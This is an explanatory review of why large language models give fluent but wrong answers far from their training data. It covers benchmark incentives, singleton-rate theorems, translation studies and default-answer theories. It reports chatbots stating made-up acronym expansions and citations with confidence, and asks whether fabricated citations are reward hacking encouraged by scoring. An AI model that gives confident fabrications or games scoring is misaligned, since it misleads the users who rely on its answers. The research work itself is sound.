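# Why large language models give fluent but wrong answers on questions far from their training data, and how human extrapolation differs

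## Fluent wrong answers and what it means to be far from the training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce text one piece at a time. They answer most everyday questions well, but when a question has little in common with the text a model learned from, the answer is often wrong and still reads just like a right one. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that is false or made up but presented as fact. They disagree about the cause. Some point to missing facts and to tests that reward guessing. Others suspect a default answer learned in training, an internal signal of ignorance that fails to control the output, or the reuse of familiar patterns where they do not fit. Researchers also disagree about whether people, when they answer questions outside their experience, do it by different means or make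 much the same mistakes.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this was a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek opened with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong and have only a few initials in common, and Claude's does not match the letters PGGB.

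None of the chatbots abstained (declined to answer). Kalai and colleagues note that a reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked for more context. ChatGPT did hedge at the start of its answer, saying that the letters can mean different things in different contexts. But this hedge was about which meaning applied, and it gave the reader no reason to doubt that the meaning ChatGPT offered was real.

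### How a model arrives at an answer

The basic operation is next-word prediction. Given the words "Einstein was born on", a model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first, and so on down the line. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

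Training has two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers over a very large collection of text so that the model assigns higher probability to the words that actually came next. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and rewards, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and sometimes declines to.

A model learns form and facts in the same way during pretraining, but the training data contains far more evidence about form. Every date in the data shows what a date looks like, whereas a private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…". A pretrained model can complete it with a well-formed date even if the correct one never appeared in its training data. Next-word prediction does not require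 checking the date against a list of known facts, and the model may assign a false date in the right format as much probability as the true one.

The harm such a guess does depends partly on how sure it sounds. Calibration is how closely stated or implied confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, so the PGGB question alone is not enough, but to a user, poor calibration looks like "Of course!" in front of a made-up expansion.

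### Three kinds of distance

A distribution shift is a difference between what a model trained on and what people ask of it. The term covers very different situations, which call for different responses.

With a *missing fact*, the answer exists but is rare in the training data or absent from it, such as a birthday given in a single obituary or the meaning of an obscure acronym. Reasoning cannot recover an arbitrary date, so a model without a search engine can do no better than abstain or guess with a warning that the answer may be wrong.

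A question can also ask about something that doesn't exist. "Who won the 1897 Nobel Prize in Physics?" has no answer, because the first prizes were awarded in 1901. Abstaining is only partly right here, because a good reply also corrects the question. To do that, a model must recognize that there was no 1897 prize, which is harder than failing to recall a name. The wording doesn't help, since only the year distinguishes the question from ordinary trivia. Researchers have built whole tests from questions about made-up concepts.

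The remaining kind is the *new combination*, where known parts must go together under a new rule. An example is the sum 27 + 35 with both numbers written in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. Seven and five make twelve, which is one nine and three over, so the last digit is 3 and the 1 carries. Two, three and the carried 1 make 6, so the answer is 63. A person or program that adds in base ten instead gets 62, which looks just as plausible. Everything needed to reach 63 is common knowledge, so "I don't know" would be a failure here too, though a less misleading one than 62.

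The boundaries between these kinds of question are not always sharp. A user who asks about an unfamiliar acronym may not know whether the model is missing a fact or the acronym has no established meaning. A real question can also combine kinds, as when a lawyer needs an obscure statute and a novel argument built on it. The distinction still matters for interpreting experiments, because a remedy such as web search can supply a missing fact without helping the model add in base nine.

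### Why distance is hard to define

The discussion so far assumes that distance from the training data can be measured. The obvious approach comes from geometry. A computer represents each example as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In symbols, it is the set of all weighted averages λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. A new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull of the training examples and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

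This matches intuition in two or three dimensions, but not in many. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue from theory and experiment that interpolation "almost surely never happens" on any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. Almost every new input falls outside the hull, including inputs that a system handles well.

The reason is that the volume of a high-dimensional object concentrates near its boundary, as explained in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), which uses the same definition. Trimming one-twentieth of a square's width from each side leaves 0.9², or 81%, of its area. Trimming a 100-dimensional cube in the same way leaves 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.003%, of its volume. Almost every point in such a cube therefore lies close to some face, and a new point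 nearly always lies beyond the earlier ones in some direction. This happens even when the new points come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Nearly every input falls outside the convex hull of the training data, so the hull cannot separate easy questions from hard ones. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that their result casts doubt on the hull as an indicator of how well a system will generalise. The result does not imply that networks extrapolate well in the everyday sense of the word.

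The result also depends on which space one measures in. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined the activity of the last hidden layer, the final stage of processing before a network's output. A second network compressed that activity to the few dimensions along which it actually varied, and better models had fewer such dimensions. In the compressed space, most test examples fell inside the hull of the training examples. The same inputs can therefore count as extrapolation or interpolation, depending on whether one uses their raw numbers or the network's internal representation of them. Even in the compressed space, Bonnasse-Gahot found that being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion.

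A useful measure of distance therefore has to be based either on frequency (how often the fact, name or method occurs in the training data) or on what the model has learned. Frequency works best for missing facts. It is less useful for non-existent things, because their frequency is zero by definition, while similar-sounding real things may be common. For new combinations it can be misleading, since every digit in the base-nine sum is very common. The important question in that case is whether the model has learned the general rule for carrying separately from the specific practice of carrying at ten.

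### Early evidence from machine translation

Machine translation researchers knew about fluent errors far from the training data before chatbots existed. Translation is convenient for studying these errors because the researchers chose the training text, so they knew what was in it, and they could check each output against a human translation of the same sentence.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained a separate German-to-English system on each of five bodies of text: laws, medical documents, software texts, translations of the Koran, and film and television subtitles. They then tested each system on all five. They did this with both neural networks and the older statistical method, which assembles a translation from stored phrase pairs. They scored the results using BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the wording matches a human translation.

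On familiar text the two methods were about equal. On unfamiliar text the neural systems were worse in almost every pairing, and their errors were of another type. The German sentence *Schaue um dich herum* means "Look around you". The neural system trained on software texts rendered it as "Switches to paused." The one trained on the Koran gave "Take heed of your own souls." Neither sentence has anything to do with the original, but each would pass without notice in the kind of text its system came from. The statistical system trained on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around", which is useless, and visibly so. (Not every neural failure was fluent. The system trained on laws gave "Sughum gravecorn".)

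Two years later, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test with the Transformer, the network design that today's language models use. They trained on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested on the other four subject areas. The table shows their BLEU scores beside those of the medical systems from 2017. The two studies used different test sentences, so the meaningful comparison is between the neural and statistical systems within each year.

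| Test text | Neural, 2017 | Statistical, 2017 | Neural, 2019 | Statistical, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (familiar) | 39.4 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 58.4 |
| Law | 3.9 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 19.8 |
| Software | 2.0 | 8.5 | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| Koran | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Subtitles | 1.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

By 2019 the neural system had caught up with the statistical system on unfamiliar text, with an average score of 11.7 against 11.8, but the two made different kinds of errors. One of the researchers judged 100 translations per subject area without knowing which system had written them, scoring fluency from the English alone and adequacy against the German. On unfamiliar text, 35% of the neural translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4% of the statistical ones. On medical text, the neural figure was 2%, no higher than for the human reference translations. The sample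 was only a few hundred sentences scored by one judge, but the gap between 35% and 4% is too wide to be explained by that judge's taste.

In one of its errors, the neural system translated a German line meaning "But be subtle about it" as "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", which is unrelated to the original.

Müller and colleagues trace this to how a neural translator works. It is essentially a language model of English whose predictions also depend on an internal representation of the German sentence. Unlike the statistical method, it has no explicit mechanism to ensure that every part of the source gets translated. If the German sentence is so unusual that its representation falls outside anything met in training, the output can effectively stop depending on it, and the network just predicts plausible medical English. The team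 tried to fix this with reconstruction, which trains the system to recover the German from its own translation. The share of hallucinations fell from 35% to 29%. With two other techniques, it was 33% and 37%.

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) connect these errors to a mismatch between training and use. A translation model is trained to predict each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it has to continue from words it produced itself, so one early mistake can lead to errors in the rest of the sentence. Chatbots also continue from their own output.

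In another experiment, Koehn and Knowles showed that a translation system can become fluent before it becomes accurate. They trained English-to-Spanish systems on growing portions of a collection of about 386 million words. With 1/1024 of the collection, the neural system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into a grammatical Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. It got some key words right at 1/512, and its translations became respectable at around 1/64. The subject area stayed the same throughout, so too little training data was enough to produce good Spanish with the wrong content. This suggests that distribution shift is one of several causes of fluent but wrong output.

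The translation studies also test frequency as a measure of distance from the training data, and it works only moderately well. In the data of Müller and colleagues, about 20% of the words in the software texts never occurred in the medical training data, against 18 to 19% for the Koran and the subtitles. All three are about equally distant by this measure, yet the neural system trained on medical texts scored 17.1 on software and only 1.1 and 3.4 on the Koran and the subtitles, respectively. This is partly because the Koran and the subtitles are harder to translate. A system trained on all five areas scored 15.9 and 18.5 on them, against 44.7 on software. But those two scores are still several times the medical system's, so neither difficulty alone nor the share of unknown words explains why it did so badly on these texts.

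Koehn and Knowles sorted words in news text by how often each had occurred in training. Their neural system correctly translated words that were absent from the training data 60.1% of the time, but words that had occurred exactly once only 52.2% of the time. Many of the absent words are names or numbers, which a system can often copy unchanged. Counting how often a word occurred in training doesn't capture what the system has learned to do with unknown words.

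Large language models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), researchers revisited the 2017 tests with a large language model, training it further on translations from one subject area and testing it on others. The model did better than the older type of neural translator on both familiar and unfamiliar text, but its quality still fell markedly when the subject changed. Some errors were mild, such as "Prediction method" for a software heading that the human translator had rendered as "Method to calculate forecast", while others were hallucinations like those of the older translators.

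### Why readers miss the errors

Koehn and Knowles worried most about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text they cannot read. In one of their examples, a German clause says that the police closed in on a man. The statistical system could not translate the verb and left it in German, producing "police einkesselte him". The neural system produced "police stabbed him". A reader without German can see that the statistical translation failed and might look the word up. The neural translation reports a stabbing that did not happen, with no visible sign of an error.

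Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in the same position, and usually has no foreign original to show a colleague. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists at the Dutch university found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Because the systems differed in both style and accuracy, the result means that good prose made up for the errors in users' eyes, not that users were indifferent to accuracy.

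Tone seems to have a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot is, the more people trust it, even when it passes on misinformation (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University). A stiff encyclopedia entry can be fluent without being conversational, but a chatbot's answers are usually both, even when they are wrong. In the same research, a tool for verifying the chatbot's claims helped users become more sceptical.

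## The view that models guess because facts are missing and guessing is rewarded

The best-known explanation of fluent wrong answers comes from Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, who worked on it at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They presented it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025 and revised it for the April 2026 *Nature* paper that opens with the PGGB question.

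They argue that a model that fits its pretraining text well will make false statements about facts which that text barely covers, even if every sentence in that text is true. They add that post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

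In its strongest form, the argument holds even if the training data and the network have no flaws. It does not depend on the Transformer design or on producing text word by word, which Kalai and colleagues consider no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Hallucination is still avoidable under this argument, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Vempala (2025) added that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

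### From writing answers to judging them

A model that writes only valid answers must in effect be able to tell valid answers from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem using a reduction, a standard technique for showing that one problem is at least as hard as another. The easier problem here is the yes/no question of whether a given response is valid.

The argument starts from a finite set of plausible texts, some valid (the set V) and the rest containing errors (the set E). The training texts follow a probability distribution p that includes no errors. This assumption favors the model, since real training data contain many errors. The trained model is another distribution, p̂, over the same texts. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

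Now imagine an exam. Half of the items are valid texts, which turn up as often as they do in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Nobody trained the model for this exam, but its probabilities can supply the answers. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the verdict is "valid". Otherwise it is "error". The share of wrong verdicts is the misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper links the two rates:

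err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof has separate cases for texts above and below the threshold. An error text above the threshold produces a wrong verdict, and it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam. The model generates that text with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the exam.

Below the threshold, the wrong verdicts are on valid texts that the model gives too little probability. Suppose these texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the exam. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability below the threshold. Valid texts account for very little of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to errors, which is again about twice the misclassification rate.

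The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to errors. It is small for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. It is large when almost any answer is valid, and a model that is poor at telling valid answers from errors can then still write valid ones.

The last term, δ, measures a weak kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts to which it gives a probability above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to close this gap because, as long as it exists, scaling the probabilities of all those texts up or down together would improve the model's predictions. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

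Suppose a model's training data doesn't include a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the exam. The misclassification rate is therefore 1/2, and δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

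The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it replies "I don't know" to everything. Such a model has a large δ, since it puts all its probability on a reply that is much rarer in the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept the consequence that a finished assistant which does not hallucinate must be poorly calibrated in this technical sense. It could still be well calibrated in the weather forecaster's sense.

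### Why spelling survives and birthdays do not

The theorem turns the question of why models write falsehoods into the question of why a classifier would fail to spot them, which statisticians understand much better. A misspelt word breaks a pattern that millions of sentences confirm, so a classifier can reject even a misspelling it has never seen. Because the classifier misclassifies almost no spellings, the theorem puts no lower limit on a model's spelling errors. A classifier has no such pattern to help it spot a wrong birthday.

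OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this with sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it sees enough labelled pictures, but no number of pictures would let it work out a pet's birthday. A model can learn how birthdays are written, but the date itself is arbitrary, so an answer can be fluent and still give the wrong date.

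Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model lacks using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 10 of them belong to species she has caught only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is 10/100, or 10%. If she has caught many species only once, there are probably many others she hasn't caught at all.

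Birthdays work the same way. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements concern people whose birthday appears just that once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthday the training text never gives. For those people the model can only guess, and it will be right one time in 365. A calibrated model that always names a date will therefore be wrong on roughly 20% of birthday questions. (The singletons need not be the birthdays it gets wrong. It may have memorized every one of them. They matter because they indicate how much is missing.)

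The formal version, for N training examples and a singleton rate sr, holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. With one million examples it drops below 8%, so the rule of thumb becomes a guarantee only with a great deal of data.

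The proof, in Kalai and colleagues' supplement, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on a birthday that never appeared in the data. It can therefore treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training, and no learning method can predict such a draw. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that nearly reaches the minimum by memorizing every fact it has seen and picking at random among the possible answers for the others.

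That model also abstains, but only as often as abstentions appear in its training text. Writers say "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, so copying their rate of abstention does not make a model abstain on the facts it lacks. Adding more abstentions to the training text therefore does not solve the problem. Country capitals, by contrast, appear so often that their singleton rate is zero. The formula then sets no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

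Missing facts are only one source of misclassification. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is 1. Models receive the word in fragments, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and got it right. Kalai and colleagues label this kind of error "poor model". The trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two, are a simpler case. They could do no better than chance at choosing between "out of her mind" and "out of his mind" when the "she" or "he" was at the start of the sentence.

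### What a guess is worth

The second half of the argument is that ordinary accuracy scoring rewards guessing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. If each error loses L points, the expected score for answering becomes p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

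| Penalty L for an error | Answer only if confidence is above | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Giving partial credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining creates the same incentive. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such schemes.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

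They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8% and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error, it scores −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. GPT-5-mini could also answer some of the questions it had abstained on. When prompted to make its best guess, it almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini under the same prompt.

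Kalai and colleagues claim that developers consider test scores when choosing data, network designs and training methods, and so end up selecting models that guess. This explanation doesn't require a model to want a high score. It is plausible, but their evidence concerns what the tests reward, and they do not trace how any particular model came to guess.

### An experiment with stated scoring

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", test questions that come with their scoring rules. To test their effect, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models and tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the model gives its first answer; otherwise it abstains.

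The prompt contained only the question in one condition and also stated the credit for abstaining in the other. Where that credit was zero, the prompt included an instruction never to abstain, so the safeguard had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Each table cell gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | One-point penalty, not stated | One-point penalty, stated |
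|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, adding the safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro lowers its score from 0.71 to 0.61, even though the model makes fewer errors. When the scoring is stated, adding the safeguard raises the score from 0.71 to 0.73. The other three models show the same reversal.

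Part of the reversal comes from the design, because choosing the better of two answers is a different procedure from abstaining when they disagree. The safeguard also improves the score when errors carry a one-point penalty that isn't mentioned in the prompt. The results therefore support penalizing errors at least as strongly as they support announcing the penalty. Announcing it also lets a cautious model keep its accuracy by guessing when errors carry no penalty.

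The models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that abstained on every question would have scored higher. Bad incentives during development may have caused this overconfidence, but it persisted even when the prompt stated better ones.

### Tests of the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on how the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination are related. They used film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and controlled the singleton rate by repeating some records more than others. They trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly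 from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, a slope below one does not contradict the theorem.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models on made-up biographies. Lower singleton rates again meant fewer hallucinations. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%, with little change in accuracy. This fits the theory, in which a less calibrated model can make fewer errors. But in two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10%. The theory does not predict this effect of timing.

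The coefficients varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide. The language models were small and several years old, and the paper's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala themselves. The experiments support the direction of the effect, but we can't use them to estimate what share of a modern chatbot's errors it explains.

Kalai and Vempala's original 2024 version of the theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under this assumption any model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. A poorly calibrated model can reliably avoid hallucinating only if it keeps to statements it has seen.

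The assumption fails in science, because known facts make some unseen statements more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. Here a singleton was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. The more singletons there were, the more often the models found correct formulas that entered a materials database after the training data ended.

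On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced more discoveries and more hallucinations as the singleton rate rose. Training on the data three or five times worsened calibration, and the relation between singletons and discoveries disappeared. A model that abstained on unfamiliar materials would avoid the false formulas but also miss the discoveries.

### Questions from outside the training distribution

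Kalai and colleagues' theorems assume that test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. This assumption is the largest gap in their argument for questions far from the training data. They concede that it is unrealistic and reply that "even higher error rates may be expected" when it fails.

They do not prove this, and whether it is true depends on how the questions differ from the training text. Suppose again that the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%. If users ask mostly about film stars, the error rate will be far lower than 20%, but if they ask about their neighbours, a model that always guesses could be wrong nearly every time. The singleton rate predicts errors only for questions that resemble the training text.

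The 2025 version lists distribution shift as a separate cause of errors, alongside missing facts and poor models, but none of its theorems cover it. Its example is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and may cause some models to answer wrongly.

The singleton rate also does not apply to sums such as 27 + 35 in base nine. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that the 2024 theory distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as the year in which *The Shining* came out, from systematic ones, such as 2.345754 being less than 8.754. A learner can get a systematic fact right without having seen it. When a model gets one wrong, the error is still a misclassification under the broader theorem, but the theorem does not explain why the model failed to learn the rule.

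### Whether models can act on the incentive

Users rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues grant that tests that don't state their scoring rules are closer to real use in this respect. They suggest that such tests could also measure whether a model judges the stakes for itself, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong elevator capacity limit, but they add that judging different harms is difficult.

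An incentive also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar scoring rule and notes that the rule does not ensure the model can do this. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether small open models follow a stated threshold. The main experiments covered 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

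At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate barely changed, falling by 0.8 percentage points. The models did little better when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right, so poor estimates of that probability cannot fully explain the problem.

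Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, to the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. This helped when Moon adjusted and tested the estimates on the same questions. When Moon adjusted them on one question set and tested them on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than offering the model "I abstain" as an option. Leading models respond more than these small ones, as the SimpleQA experiment showed, but a high rate of abstention does not by itself show that a model's decision to abstain depends on the stakes.

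*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that a language model only computes the next token, so it never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. On this view, rewards can shape the style of its output but cannot make it stop generating. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more probable. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The scoring argument does not settle whether anything inside a model registers that a fact is missing.

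### False references and the role of reward

Made-up references to books and articles are among the most familiar hallucinations, and they are hard to explain with the singleton account. Authors publicize their work, so a publication usually appears many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, and hallucinations rare. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so a higher rate does not contradict it. They suggest that a poor model could be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The reply is logically sound, but it means that the singleton rate does not explain these hallucinations.

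In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) measured how often a reference must appear in the training data for a model to recall it accurately. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Accuracy rose with the paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a proxy for how often the paper appeared in the training data.

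The turning point came at around 90 citations, and recall became nearly verbatim only at about 1,200. The model learned titles and first authors earliest, while journals and page numbers took far more repetition. The model was prompted to leave any uncertain field blank. One hundred references from one model is a small sample, but in this case the split between seen and unseen facts, on which the singleton rate depends, clearly did not match the split between right and wrong answers.

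If models can get even repeated facts wrong, it matters more whether rewards push them to guess. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models at successive stages of training. Some questions called for citations of well-known works, some called for citations of obscure ones, and some had no correct citation.

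The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the three original pretrained ones. Naboulsi also built an automatic judge that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed. It chose the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, largely because they cited more.

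These results are what one would expect if training had rewarded answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting data, that the increase would be greatest where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, including requests for sources they don't have. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training, as some fine-tuning experiments do.

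## The view that models fall back on a default answer learned in training

Katie Kang, Sergey Levine and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that when an input contains little that a network can use, the output moves towards a default answer. This is the answer that would have done best in training if the network had no access to its inputs. Depending on the training, it can be cautious or made up. The researchers first developed the idea on image classifiers, then tested it on a small language model by changing the rewards in its training to see whether its answers would change too.

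### The best answer without looking

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, define the optimal constant solution as the single output that gives the lowest average loss over the training data. The loss L is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction, which training reduces step by step. For N training examples with correct labels y₁ to y_N, the definition is:

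f* = the f that minimises (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + … + L(f, y_N)]

The best constant answer depends only on the loss and the correct answers in the training data. If 70% of the training photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, a program that has to answer without seeing the photograph does best, under the usual loss for classifiers, by always giving "cat" a probability of 70%. If the task is to estimate people's ages and the loss is the squared error, the best constant is the average age in the training data.

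Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on different material, such as sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces, or skin lesions from patients in other countries. To measure how much the test data differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. For each test example, the classifier gave a probability that it came from the test data, and the score is the average of these probabilities. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the two apart, and 1 means it always could.

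As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution. Some of the networks also predicted their own margin of error, which grew with the shift, as it should if the hypothesis is correct. This suggests that the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

The evidence from text was weaker. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues increased the shift by keeping only misclassified reviews in the unfamiliar test set. Classifiers tend to be less confident on examples they misclassify, so this selection may explain part of the predictions' movement towards the constant.

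### Why the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network multiplies the representation it receives, φ, by a table of weights, W, and then adds constants called biases, b, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues found that Wφ became smaller in the later layers as images became less familiar, in tests using rotated handwritten digits and noisy photographs.

Their explanation is that training tunes the weights to a few directions that matter for the training data. The representation of an unfamiliar image lies mostly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of it, and the constants largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues also calculated what a network would output if the representation in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

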